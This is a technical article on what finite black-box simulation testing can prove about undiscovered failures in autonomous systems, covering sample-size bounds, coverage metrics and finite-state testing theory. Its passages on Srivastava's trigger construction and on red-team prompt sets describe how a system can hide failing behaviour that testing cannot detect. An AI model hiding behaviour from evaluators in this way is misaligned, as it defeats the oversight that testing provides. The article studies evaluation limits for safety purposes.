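# What a finite black-box scenario search can prove about undiscovered failures

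## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Engineers test self-driving cars, drones and other autonomous systems largely in simulation, where they can stage situations that would be dangerous or expensive to stage in the real world, then change something and try again. In scenario search, the tester describes a family of situations with a handful of adjustable numbers, and a computer program picks their values. The simulator runs the system under those values and records the outcome, and the process repeats, often thousands of times. The usual purpose is to find situations in which the system fails, so that its developers can fix it.

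When a search finds no failures, the tester would like to conclude that none exist. Whether a finite number of runs can ever support that conclusion is a mathematical question, and the answer depends mostly on what the tester is willing to assume about the system.

### Scenarios, margins and failure regions

Suppose a tester is checking software meant to steer an unmanned aircraft clear of other traffic. The tester simulates encounters with one other aircraft, the intruder, and describes each encounter by six parameters: the intruder's starting distance, bearing, height relative to the unmanned aircraft, speed, and climb rate, and the delay in the unmanned aircraft's sensor. Each parameter has a lowest and a highest value, which the tester rescales to 0 and 1. A scenario *x* is then a point in a six-dimensional cube, called the *scenario space*. With *d* parameters, the cube has *d* dimensions.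 The choice of parameters limits any later claim, because the cube doesn't include scenarios outside those parameters, such as an intruder changing speed halfway through the encounter.

The collision-avoidance software is a *black box*, a system that the tester can run and observe but not inspect. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) apply the term in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* when the model of a system is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The second case covers a lot of modern software. Analysts can verify some properties of a small neural network from its weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for that, so a developer with all the code may be no better able to verify the system than an outsider.

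From each run the tester computes a *safety margin* g(*x*), a number that is negative when the system fails. For collision avoidance the obvious choice is the miss distance, the gap between the two aircraft at their closest. Aviation has a more exact rule, which Corso and colleagues use as an example: a near mid-air collision occurs if the horizontal separation is below 500 feet at the same moment as the vertical separation is below 100 feet. One way to turn this rule into a margin is

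$$g(x) = \min_t \, \max\left(\frac{d_h(t)}{500}, \frac{d_v(t)}{100}\right) - 1,$$

where $d_h(t)$ and $d_v(t)$ are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet at time *t*. The maximum picks out whichever separation is doing more to keep the aircraft apart, and the minimum over time picks out the worst moment. If at that moment the aircraft are 600 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically, the margin is 0.2. At 300 feet and 50 feet it is −0.4, a failure. For now the simulator is deterministic, so the same six numbers always produce the same flight and the same margin.

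Failing scenarios often have failing neighbors. For example, the software might respond badly to an intruder that climbs steeply from below while the sensor lags, so that every sufficiently similar encounter ends in a near collision. A connected set of failing scenarios is a *failure region*, and a small one is a *pocket*.

A program can search for failures in two broad ways. In *independent sampling*, it draws each scenario at random, regardless of earlier results. In *adaptive search*, it uses earlier results to choose new scenarios, on the assumption that a failure is more likely to be found near a run with a margin of 0.1 than near one with a margin of 3. Simulated annealing moves through the scenario space at random with a preference for lower margins. Evolutionary algorithms generate new scenarios from the most dangerous ones found so far. Other methods fit a statistical model of the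 margin, called a *surrogate*, and use it to choose each run.

The tester of the unmanned aircraft has made 10,000 runs. The margin was positive in every one.

### Finding a failure, estimating its probability, proving absence

Testers use the same simulators, and often the same algorithms, for different tasks, so they can easily mistake success at one for success at another.

The simplest task is *falsification*, which means finding a failure. It produces a concrete scenario that anybody can rerun. Corso and colleagues list the search for the most likely failure separately, but it also produces a single failing scenario. Another task is to estimate the probability of failure, given a model of how often each scenario occurs in practice. The aircraft tester wants a *completeness claim*, the statement that the search has found every failure region of a named kind, or that none exists. The survey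 leaves proof of absence to formal verification, which relies on a mathematical model of the system that a black-box tester doesn't have.

Falsification helps little with completeness because one failing scenario refutes the claim "this system never fails", but a search that finds no failures doesn't prove it. The margin of a complex system generally has many local minima, so an adaptive search can run most of its tests near a minimum where the system doesn't fail and miss a failure region elsewhere. A search that finds fifty failures in one region gives good evidence about that region but little about what remains undiscovered.

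Probability estimation looks more promising, since it does at least yield a statement about the whole scenario space. Write $P_{\text{fail}}$ for the probability that a scenario drawn from the tester's model ends in failure. Corso and colleagues give a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, for a record without failures. Had $P_{\text{fail}}$ been $p_0$ or more, the chance of N independent runs all passing would be at most

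$$2e^{-2Np_0^2}.$$

With N = 10,000, this drops to 5% at a $p_0$ of about 1.4%. So if the aircraft's tester drew the scenarios independently from the model, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.4% of encounters end in a near collision. Hoeffding's inequality is loose when the record contains no failures, and exact counting gives a much smaller figure, though never zero.

An upper bound on $P_{\text{fail}}$ limits only the total probability of failure. A total of 1% could come from one failure region or from a hundred regions of 0.01% each, and the bound is consistent with either. The total also depends on the probability model. A failure region in a corner of the cube that the model treats as nearly impossible adds next to nothing to $P_{\text{fail}}$, however large its share of the scenario space. A tester can estimate $P_{\text{fail}}$ equally well whether they know of several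 failure regions or have found none of those that exist.

*Importance sampling*, the standard remedy for rare failures, has a related weakness. The tester draws more scenarios from the dangerous parts of the space, then weights the results to undo the bias. But the tester learns where the dangerous parts are from failures already found. If the sampling rarely visits a region of undiscovered failures, the estimated failure probability will most likely be too low, and the data will not show the error.

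For many purposes, completeness doesn't matter. Some systems will always fail occasionally, and for those a certifying authority needs a trustworthy failure probability. Completeness matters more when nobody trusts the probability model, or when even one failure region would be unacceptable, wherever it was.

Corso and colleagues ask when testing is complete and describe several measures of *coverage*, or how thoroughly the tests fill the scenario space. One is *dispersion*, the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test point. Because dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions, some testers lay a grid over the space and score how close the tests come to the grid points, with 1 as the best score. The score depends heavily on the grid. In the aircraft example, 64 runs, one at each corner of the cube, would score 1 on a grid with two values per parameter.

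Even a good coverage measure of this sort describes only where the tests are. If the tester replaces the collision-avoidance software with a much worse version and reruns the same 10,000 scenarios, the dispersion does not change. To conclude from well-spread tests that no failure region is left, the tester needs a premise about how the system behaves between the tests, and without one no finite number of runs is enough.

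### What recent coverage scores count

Search methods keep getting better at finding failures, and their developers also report better coverage. It pays to look at the denominators.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested two automated driving programs in three traffic situations, with 3, 4 and 11 parameters. Their method combines a fast, crude simulator with a slow, realistic one, and uses the fast one only when a trained classifier predicts that both would give the same verdict on a scenario. Counting only failures that the slow simulator confirmed, it found on average 2.1 times as many as a search that used the slow simulator alone, and 1.6 times as many as a search with a surrogate. Its coverage scores in the three situations were 94%, 100% and 88%, each the highest of the four methods compared.

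Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failing runs of all four methods, described each run by features such as minimum distance and top speed, and grouped similar runs into clusters. They scored each method by the share of these clusters it had reached. A score of 100% does not mean that a method found every kind of failure, because a kind that all four methods missed has no cluster and lowers no method's score. A solitary failure does not form a cluster either, because the minimum size was three runs for one driving program and six for the other, and a search is likely to hit a small pocket of failures only once.

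In the same experiments, the team took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, and so had never been run in the slow one, and ran them there. In the emergency-braking situation, where coverage was 94%, 20% of the sample failed. In the highway situation, 16% failed. These need not be new kinds of failure, since some may lie in regions the search had already found, but the recorded passes were wrong too often to support a claim of completeness. Across all scenarios, the two simulators agreed on 78.5% for one driving program and 62.3% for the other. A completeness claim based on simulation applies first to the simulated system, and whether it also holds for the real one is a separate question.

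Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, also combine a stand-in that is easy to test with a target system that is hard to test. Their method uses a limited number of target tests to correct the stand-in's failure signals, then chooses new tests that look likely to fail and that differ from earlier ones. Across driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as the methods they compared it with. They measure coverage as the average pairwise distance between the failures found, so the score rises when those failures are more spread out. This measure is practical because it can be computed without knowing how many failures exist, but for the same reason two searches could score the same even if one left a single failure region undiscovered and the other left a thousand.

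In one of their own experiments, on perception failures in a driving dataset, the version of the method that chose tests only for novelty had the highest coverage (0.91) but the lowest figure for failures found at the milder of two severity thresholds (0.11). The version with the lowest coverage (0.48) had the highest figure at that threshold (0.32).

Neither team claims to have found everything, and these scores are reasonable for ranking one search method against another. A score that supported a completeness claim would need the total number of existing failure regions as its denominator, and nobody knows that number for a black box.

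### Vehicles, weapons and "sufficient confidence"

Corso and colleagues write that, in practice, testers call a system safe if its estimated failure probability is below some threshold or if they have found no failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances. Relying on "adequate" exploration is hard to avoid for cars and aircraft, because real-world tests can be too dangerous during development and events that unfold over time multiply the number of possible scenarios. Failures may be extremely rare by the time a system is mature, so it is not unusual for a search late in development to find none.

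A rare encounter on a public road will probably stay rare, but a weapon faces an opponent. An enemy who discovers that a drone mishandles one approach will use that approach again. The earlier estimate of how often such encounters happen then no longer holds, and the important question is whether the failure region exists at all.

The main American policy text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it also covers semi-autonomous weapons. It would apply to the aircraft in the example only if the aircraft were part of a weapon system. The directive requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, and "realistic" developmental and operational testing. Along with training and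 doctrine, these measures must provide "sufficient confidence" in how the weapon will behave. The Department's summary of the policy also lists performance and reliability that the weapon has demonstrated "under realistic conditions".

Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in a review that the directive's glossary lists human error, breakdowns in the interaction between people and machines, and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. To cover those causes in a simulation, a tester has to represent them with parameters, and every parameter adds a dimension to the scenario space.

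Paul Scharre, who annotated the new text of the directive for the think tank CNAS (2023), pointed out that "ensure" in the 2012 version had become "provide sufficient confidence". He rightly called this a softer requirement, though it may be the only one of the two that testing could meet. The new phrase does not specify how many runs are enough, what chance of missing a failure region is tolerable, or how small a region must be before it stops mattering.

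The directive's wording may since have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update it, followed by annual reviews. The update was still pending when Tan (2026) discussed it in late July in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the deadline fell on 3 September. According to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, the memorandum also makes "assurance" one of four pillars of policy, under which AI systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It calls for a joint strategy on AI risk management and assurance, and for a roadmap that includes an AI test range. Even with these goals and facilities, a tester would still need a standard of evidence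 to decide when to stop.

The tester of the unmanned aircraft is in that position. The log contains 10,000 points in a six-dimensional cube, with a positive margin at each, and the draft report still needs a completeness claim. The claim the tester can make depends on how the points were chosen and on what the tester can justifiably assume about g at the untested points.

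## Why no finite search proves absence without an assumption

A log of passing runs rules out every system that fails in one of the recorded scenarios. To support a completeness claim, the log would have to rule out every system that fails in any scenario, and no finite log can do this.

### Two systems with the same log

1. The tester has run N scenarios, and the safety margin was positive in all of them.
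2. Pick any scenario *z* that is not among the N. Since the list is finite, some small ball around *z* contains no test point.
3. Define a second system that behaves exactly like the first outside the ball and fails everywhere inside it. For the unmanned aircraft, this could be the same software with one extra condition that disables the avoidance maneuver in those encounters.
4. Run the second system on the same N scenarios. Every flight and every margin comes out as before, so the two logs are identical.
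5. The tester sees only the log. If it leads them to declare the first system free of failures, it leads them to declare the same of the second, and this time they are wrong.

So any rule for inferring completeness from logs either yields a false claim about some system or never yields a completeness claim. Recording more about each run doesn't help, because the second system reproduces the whole flight, not just the margin. Nor does raising N, because the argument works for any finite N.

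Dismissing the second system as contrived relies on knowledge of how people build such systems, which isn't in the log. Probably nobody would deliberately write software that fails in one arbitrary ball, although lookup tables and mode switches can make a program behave differently in a small part of its input space.

The failing set can be large. The second system could pass in the N tested scenarios and fail in every other scenario. Single points have no volume, so the failing set has the same volume as the whole scenario space. With two or more parameters, it is also connected, so it is a single failure region.

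No realistic system would pass only at isolated points, so suppose that every passing run guarantees a pass for all scenarios within a distance of 0.05 in the scaled cube. In six dimensions, a ball of radius *r* has volume $\pi^3 r^6/6$, which is about 8 × 10⁻⁸ for *r* = 0.05. Ten thousand of these balls cover at most 0.08% of the cube, even if none overlap. The aircraft could fail everywhere in the remaining 99.9% and still pass all ten thousand runs. With a radius of 0.1, it could still fail in about 95% of the cube.

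An assumed minimum volume *p* therefore can't guarantee that a fixed list of tests will find a failure, however large *p* is, because someone who knows the list can always construct a failure region that avoids every test on it. A minimum volume is useful when the system is fixed before the tester draws scenarios at random. The tester can then bound the probability of missing the failure region, but can't be certain of finding it.

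### Adaptive search

An adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose each new scenario, also cannot distinguish the two systems above. The first scenario gives the same result on both, so the search chooses the same second scenario, which again gives the same result, and so on to the end. If the search makes random choices, the same argument holds once its random numbers are fixed in advance.

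The same reasoning limits how often an adaptive search succeeds when nobody designs the failure region to defeat it. Suppose that chance decides where the failing set lies, in such a way that every scenario has the same probability ε of falling inside it, and that outside this set the system behaves exactly like a safe one. Until its first failure, the search sees only what the safe system would have shown it. Its choices up to that point therefore follow a list of *m* scenarios that was settled before chance placed the failing set. Each scenario on the list has probability ε of failing, so

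$$P(\text{at least one of } m \text{ queries fails}) \le m\varepsilon.$$

Dividing the range of each of the six aircraft parameters into ten equal slices splits the parameter space into a million boxes. If the aircraft fails throughout one box, chosen at random, and nowhere else, a search of 10,000 runs has at most a 1% chance of finding the failure, because it can visit at most 10,000 boxes. This limit holds even though the failing box spans a tenth of every parameter's range. It applies to any search method, including simulated annealing, evolutionary algorithms, and searches with a surrogate.

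The bound assumes that "outside this set the system behaves exactly like a safe one", but many real systems behave differently near a failure. Miss distance often shrinks gradually as an encounter gets worse, and an adaptive search can then reach a failure far sooner than random sampling would. The assumption that failures have low-margin scenarios near them may well be true of encounters in which the aircraft turns a little too late. It could be false if the software discarded the sensor track for a certain combination of speed and bearing, because the margin could then stay large right up to the edge of the failure region.

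### Bounds on the error of a risk estimate

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves the hitting bound for a different kind of failing set. A hash function assigns every input a number between 0 and 1 as if at random, and the system misbehaves wherever the number is below ε. The failing inputs are therefore scattered throughout the input space, with no pattern to follow. Srivastava's proof requires the numbers at any *m* inputs to be independent of one another. The simpler argument above doesn't require this independence, so the bound also holds when the failing set is a single solid box.

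Srivastava's main concern is the error in estimating risk after deployment. The model has inputs of a special kind, called triggers, on which a safe and an unsafe system differ, while on all other inputs the two are indistinguishable. Triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share *q* of the inputs in deployment. Write ℓ for the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, with loss on a scale from 0 to 1. For a passive evaluator, who draws *m* test inputs independently, any method of estimating the deployment risk has an expected error of at least

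$$\frac{q\,\ell}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

on one of the two systems. The last factor is the probability that no trigger turns up in the sample, in which case the evaluator has no way of knowing which system produced the data.

Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time. Suppose that snow appears in one test scenario in 100,000 and that this owner drives only in snow. Compare a safe car with an unsafe one that always fails in snow and never otherwise. The owner's true risk is 0 with the safe car and 1 with the unsafe one. After 10,000 independent test runs, the bound is about 0.23, which means that for at least one of the two cars, the estimate of this risk will be off by at least about 0.23 on average.

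For an adaptive evaluator, the corresponding bound is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\ell}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon),$$

which for the same ε, ℓ and *m* comes to about two in a million. That looks like a great victory for adaptive search, but it mostly reflects the construction. If a hash function scatters the triggers without any pattern, they are on average as rare in deployment as in testing, so overlooking them costs little in estimated risk. The probability of overlooking them is still at least 90%. For a completeness claim, this second number is the important one.

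The paper is a single-author preprint and warrants caution. A later proof, about evaluators who can inspect a model's internals, still contains an abandoned calculation followed by a corrected formula. The sampling bounds quoted here have short proofs that use standard steps, and readers can check the hitting bound without the paper. Srivastava states that the constructions are worst cases and don't imply that typical trained models hide behavior in this way. The results therefore show what black-box testing can't rule out, but they give little evidence about how likely such a system is.

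### Finding every failure eventually

Some search methods provably find every failure region if they run for long enough. Independent sampling has this property if every part of the scenario space has some chance of being drawn. Each draw lands in a given failure region of positive volume with some probability ε > 0, so the probability that *m* draws all miss it is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which shrinks to zero as *m* grows. An adaptive search has the same property if it spends a fixed share of its runs on random scenarios.

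Enough runs will very probably find any given failure region, but the number required grows without limit as the region shrinks, so no fixed number is enough for every possible region. With 10,000 independent uniform runs, the chance of missing a region that fills a millionth of the cube is 99%. With a billion runs, the chance is the same for a region that fills a hundred-billionth.

Even when ε is known, a tester who searches for the average waiting time may still find no failure. In Srivastava's example, where ε = 0.001, the first failure comes after 1,000 draws on average, but a tester who stops at 1,000 has a 37% chance of having seen none. By Srivastava's formula, a 95% chance of detection requires 2,996 draws, and a 99% chance requires 4,606. All these numbers depend on ε, which the tester must assume because the log doesn't contain it. Corso and colleagues are right that confidence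 rises with further passing runs, but without an assumption about ε, nobody can say how far it has risen when testing stops.

### Machines with a limited number of states

The two-systems argument also applies to machines with memory. Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* studies what an experimenter can learn about an unknown machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. Moore's machines have finitely many internal states, which the experimenter can't see, and each input moves the machine from one state to another. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have given the same results, even though some further experiment would tell the two apart.

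Moore also showed that a finite experiment can identify the machine if the experimenter knows in advance how many states it has, every state can be reached from every other, and no two states behave identically. Knowing the number of states leaves only finitely many other machines for the experiment to rule out.

Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, turned a limit of this kind into a practical test method, now usually called the W-method. Chow was checking a software design with *n* states against an unknown correct version that could have up to *m* states. The theorem also holds when the known machine is the specification and the unknown one is a black box that is supposed to implement it.

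The method needs two sets of input sequences, P and W, both derived from the known machine. The sequences in P reach every state and follow every transition out of it. For any two states, at least one sequence in W produces different outputs. If the unknown machine has no more states than the known one, the tester runs each sequence in P followed by each sequence in W. This checks that every transition gives the right output and leads to the right state.

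If the unknown machine may have more states, W alone might not separate them all. Chow's remedy is to insert extra inputs between the two parts. With X standing for the set of all single inputs, the second part becomes

$$Z = W \,\cup\, X\cdot W \,\cup\, \dots \,\cup\, X^{m-n}\cdot W,$$

where $X^i \cdot W$ means every string of *i* inputs followed by every sequence in W. The proof that this is enough is a counting argument. Suppose the unknown machine has been consistent with the known one so far. Then W sorts its states into at least *n* groups. If some group still holds two states that differ, adding another layer of inputs must split at least one group. After *m* − *n* layers there are at least *m* groups, and since the machine has at most *m* states, each state is alone in its group. Nothing is left for a hidden difference to hide in. If all the outputs agree, the two machines are equivalent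 on every input sequence of any length, including the infinitely many that nobody ran.

That strong claim of completeness from a finite number of tests has conditions besides the state limit. Both machines must accept the same inputs, start from a fixed state and respond deterministically, and neither may contain redundant states. Chow also excludes programs in which counters or other variables affect the order of operations, unless their ranges are small enough for each value to be treated as a separate state.

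The size of the test set depends on how many extra states the tester allows. With *k* possible inputs, each additional layer of Z is *k* times as large as the one before. Chow applied the method by hand to three designs, assuming no extra states. The first row below gives the resulting test counts, and the other rows are rough estimates that multiply those counts by *k* for each extra state.

| Extra states allowed | Process control (5 states, 4 inputs) | Telephone switching (11 states, 5 inputs) | Graphics commands (7 states, 18 inputs) |
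|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 135 | about 400 |
| 1 | 190 | 680 | 7,200 |
| 2 | 770 | 3,400 | 130,000 |
| 3 | 3,100 | 17,000 | 2.3 million |
| 5 | 49,000 | 420,000 | 760 million |

A budget of 10,000 test sequences would cover three extra states in the process-control design, two in the telephone design and one in the graphics design.

A cleverer test set can't avoid this growth. A faulty machine's extra states can work like a combination lock, in which each correct input in a secret sequence moves the machine one state closer to the failure and any wrong input returns it to normal operation. Each extra state adds one input to the sequence, which multiplies the number of possible sequences by *k*. The tester has to try them all because the machine's outputs don't show any progress through the sequence.

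Even with no extra states allowed, the method can catch errors that ordinary coverage misses. In the process-control design, Chow found a sequencing error that a test set could miss even if it exercised every transition, or every pair of consecutive transitions. A test that only exercises a transition checks its output but may not reveal that the machine has ended up in the wrong state.

In Chow's account, the limit *m* is a human estimate, usually based on the design at hand. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the test results don't show this. Chow's running example is a four-state machine that prints the comments in a text and ignores the rest. A version that works for the first thousand comments and then stops printing needs about a thousand states to keep count. It would pass every test in a set built for four or even ten states.

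A tester could take *m* from the hardware, since any computer has a finite memory and so a finite number of states. Peleska (2008), a tutorial on testing, rejects this because the resulting limit is far too large for any practical test. A single 64-bit counter can hold about 18 billion billion values. Corso and colleagues warn that model checking, a form of automated proof that some researchers have adapted to black boxes, may need a prohibitive, possibly infinite, number of samples to prove that failures are absent.

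### Stating the hypothesis with the tests

Chow's theorem concerns one kind of machine and one kind of assumption. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) later worked out a general form. They considered a finite test set and its hypotheses usable only if the tests never reject a correct program and, when the hypotheses hold, accept only correct ones. Gaudel's *Testing can be formal, too* (1995) developed this into a theory of testing against a formal specification.

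Gaudel begins with the *exhaustive test set*, which contains every test that the specification implies and is usually infinite. To make this set finite, the tester adds hypotheses about the program. A *uniformity hypothesis* divides the inputs into subdomains and assumes that if the program is right for one input in a subdomain, it is right for all of them. A *regularity hypothesis* assumes that if the program is right for every input up to a certain size, it is right for larger ones too. Gaudel calls the pair (H, T) of hypotheses and tests a *testing context* and insists that nobody should present T without H.

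A small example comes from Gaudel's 2017 lecture slides, *Testing from Formal Specifications, a unifying framework*. The program must return the larger of two integers *a* and *b*. The specification has three subdomains, *a* = *b*, *a* > *b* and *b* > *a*, so under the uniformity hypothesis one test from each is enough. Suppose the program compares the numbers by computing *a* − *b* and checking the sign. In 32-bit arithmetic, if *a* is two billion and *b* is minus two billion, the difference overflows and comes out negative, so the program returns the wrong number. Three tests with small integers would all pass. The hypothesis is false here because the program has a boundary that isn't in the specification. This is always a risk when a tester derives subdomains from the specification of a black box.

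The theory also explains why failures and passes are unequal evidence. Any finite selection from the exhaustive test set is *unbiased*, Gaudel's word for never rejecting a correct program, so a failed test counts against the program whatever the hypotheses are. Concluding from passed tests that the program is correct does depend on the hypotheses. They can range from almost nothing, which requires the tester to run the exhaustive set, to the hypothesis that the program is correct, which makes the empty test set sufficient. Gaudel includes this last case as a legitimate extreme of the definition, so a testing context can be formally valid yet provide little evidence of correctness if H already contains the conclusion.

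At the other extreme, Gaudel writes in the slides that there is no sensible way to test a system that could be "any demonic system". Some hypotheses can be checked in other ways, such as through static checks of the program or knowledge of its environment. *Formal Methods for Software Testing*, a later abstract on the same theory, adds that explicit hypotheses can show which proofs, further tests or instrumentation would complement the test set.

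For the unmanned aircraft, a uniformity hypothesis would mean cutting the cube into boxes and assuming that the outcome is the same throughout each box. With 10,000 runs, the tester could cover exactly 10,000 boxes by dividing four of the parameters into five slices each and the other two into four. Under that assumption, one passing run in every box would prove that no failure region exists. The tester would have to place the runs deliberately, because 10,000 independent uniform draws would leave about 37% of the boxes empty. They would also have to believe that changing the intruder's speed, climb rate and bearing together, each by a fifth or a quarter of its range, never turns a pass into a near collision. Few people who have watched two aircraft converge would believe that. Chow's limit on states is just as hard to use here, because the encounters vary continuously and nobody has a small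 state machine for the software. A more believable hypothesis for this aircraft would have to concern how large its failure regions are, or how fast its margin can change between one encounter and the next.

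## Assuming a minimum volume for failure regions

The simplest assumption about size is a *minimum volume*: any failure region fills at least a share *p* of the scenario space, whatever its position or shape. The tester then draws scenarios at random, as many testers already do, and uses *p* and the number of draws to calculate an upper bound on the chance that every draw missed such a region.

### The runs needed to find one region

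Suppose the tester of the unmanned aircraft draws each scenario independently and uniformly from the six-dimensional cube. By the formula already used for independent sampling, the chance that N draws all miss a failure region of volume *p* is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

This is the *miss probability*. If the tester will tolerate a miss probability of at most δ, taking logarithms gives the number of runs:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-p}} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

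At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the tester needs 59 runs for *p* = 5%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Srivastava's figure of 2,996 for 0.1% comes from the approximation on the right. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) already stated the formula for control systems as an if-and-only-if condition, and credited the "if" half to earlier work by Khargonekar and Tikku and by Tempo, Bai and Dabbene.

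Since ln 20 is about 3, N clean runs rule out a failure region of volume 3/N or more at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies the exact version to eight public sets of harmful prompts for language models. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but the largest has 2,100, too few to rule out 0.1%. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand would still have a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts.

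For the aircraft's 10,000 clean runs, the rule gives 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality gave 1.4% for the same log, about 45 times as much.

This calculation does not depend on the number of dimensions, because a draw lands in the region with probability *p* whether the cube has six dimensions or six hundred. In *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) prove a slightly stronger result that also covers systems with random noise. If *r* is the lowest margin in N independent runs, then with probability at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, at most a fraction ε of the scenario space produces a margin below *r*. So if the aircraft's worst run had a margin of 0.07, the tester could say that at most 0.03% of the cube has a margin below 0.07, not just below zero. Akella and colleagues checked the underlying theorem on three known distributions,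 drawing 5,000 samples at a time, and all 360 bounds were correct.

A region of fixed width fills a smaller share of the cube with every parameter added, so the same minimum volume *p* is a stronger assumption in more dimensions. Lowering *p* to keep covering such regions brings back the usual explosion in test cases.

### Every region at once

A system may have several failure regions, and finding each with probability 95% doesn't mean finding all of them with probability 95%. Separate regions don't overlap, however, so at most 1/*p* regions of volume *p* or more fit in the cube. The chance of missing at least one is no greater than the sum of the chances of missing each:

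$$\frac{1}{p}(1-p)^N \le \frac{1}{p}e^{-pN}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

$$N = \frac{1}{p}\left(\ln\frac{1}{p} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

This many runs are enough whatever the shapes of the regions, including thin sheets and long threads.

| Minimum volume *p* | One region, 95% | One region, 99% | Every region, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 120 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 761 |
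| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,904 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 122,061 |

The aircraft's 10,000 runs are just enough for *p* = 0.1%. Before the first run, the tester could have guaranteed at least a 95% chance that the sample would hit every failure region filling at least 0.1% of the cube.

After a clean log, the tester can do better and doesn't need the last column. A sample with no failures missed every failure region, including the largest. If any region of volume *p* exists, the chance of a clean log is therefore at most $(1-p)^N$, however many other regions there are. So the 0.03% from the one-region formula applies to every region, and also to the combined volume of all failure regions. If the tester can justify a minimum volume of 0.03%, they can make the full completeness claim, that the aircraft has no failure region in this cube, at 95% confidence.

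The larger number of runs supports a claim that still holds when some runs fail. If 60 of the 10,000 runs had failed, the zero-failure formula would no longer apply, but the tester could still say, with 95% confidence, that every failure region filling at least 0.1% of the cube contained at least one of those 60 runs.

"95% confidence" describes the sampling procedure. If the aircraft had a region of that size, the procedure would miss it at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that no such region exists, because that chance also depends on how likely such a region was before testing.

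A tester cannot tell from the log whether the assumed minimum volume is wrong. Suppose the real failure region fills 0.001% of the cube, a thirtieth of what the tester assumed. Ten thousand independent draws miss it 90% of the time. The bound on the total failing volume still holds, since it doesn't assume a minimum, but the completeness claim is false.

### Why the system must come before the sample

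The expression $(1-p)^N$ is the chance that $N$ random draws all miss a region that was fixed before the draws were made. It doesn't apply to a region whose position depends on the draws, such as one built to avoid a known list of tests. Developers acting in good faith can also create a milder form of this dependence.

For example, an earlier version of the collision-avoidance software fails in 0.12% of the cube, and 12 of the tester's 10,000 runs fail. The developers study those 12 encounters and patch the software until all of them pass, but the patch changes the aircraft's behavior only in encounters very similar to those 12. The tester reruns the same 10,000 scenarios, gets 10,000 passes, and reports that at most 0.03% of the cube fails. The true figure is still close to 0.12%. With 10,000 fresh scenarios, the tester would expect about 12 failures, and the chance of seeing none would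 be roughly six in a million.

A better patch might have repaired the whole region, but the rerun can't distinguish the two patches because both were made to pass it.

The same mistake can occur in proofs. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) questions a step in several earlier safety guarantees because a bound that holds for each choice fixed in advance doesn't automatically hold for a choice made after seeing the data.

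Reusing a test suite on new versions is a subtler case. If the team had written 20 versions before seeing any results, the chance that at least one version with a failing volume of *p* or more passed the whole suite would be at most

$$20\,(1-p)^N.$$

To keep this at 5% with 10,000 runs, the tester would have to accept *p* = 0.06% instead of 0.03%, a modest increase for covering 20 versions. But real teams write version two after seeing how version one did, and whether the bound still holds depends on what they saw. It holds if they learn only that a version did not pass the whole suite. Until a version passes, the feedback is always "failed", so the team could have written down its sequence of versions before anybody drew the sample. If the developers see which scenarios failed, each new version can depend on the sample in an enormous number of ways, and the factor of 20 is no longer enough.

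A tester can therefore keep one suite for many versions by hiding the scenarios and reporting only a single verdict for each version. Most developers would dislike this, since they need failing scenarios to find the fault. It is more practical to give them one set of scenarios for debugging and draw a fresh set for the final claim. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) examines a similar problem in AI agents that modify themselves and score each new version on the same benchmark.

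### Runs that only look independent

The formula also requires each draw to have the same chance *p* of hitting the region, regardless of earlier results. Srivastava points out that it doesn't carry over to adaptive queries. Suppose the aircraft's tester made 1,000 uniform draws, then used the other 9,000 runs for an adaptive search around the lowest margins found. If the failure region is elsewhere, those 9,000 runs may have no chance of hitting it. Only the 1,000 uniform draws count toward the guarantee, so the tester can rule out a failing volume of 0.3% but not of 0.03%. Those draws would miss a region of 0.1% volume 37% of the time. The adaptive runs might well find a failure sooner, but a tester who counts them as independent overstates the result tenfold.

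Near-duplicate tests similarly weaken the evidence, even without adaptive search. A tester might draw 100 encounters at random and make 100 slight variations of each, giving a log of 10,000 entries. If the variations of each encounter all fall inside the failure region or all fall outside it, the log provides only about as much evidence as 100 random draws, which is enough to rule out only failure regions that fill about 3% of the cube or more.

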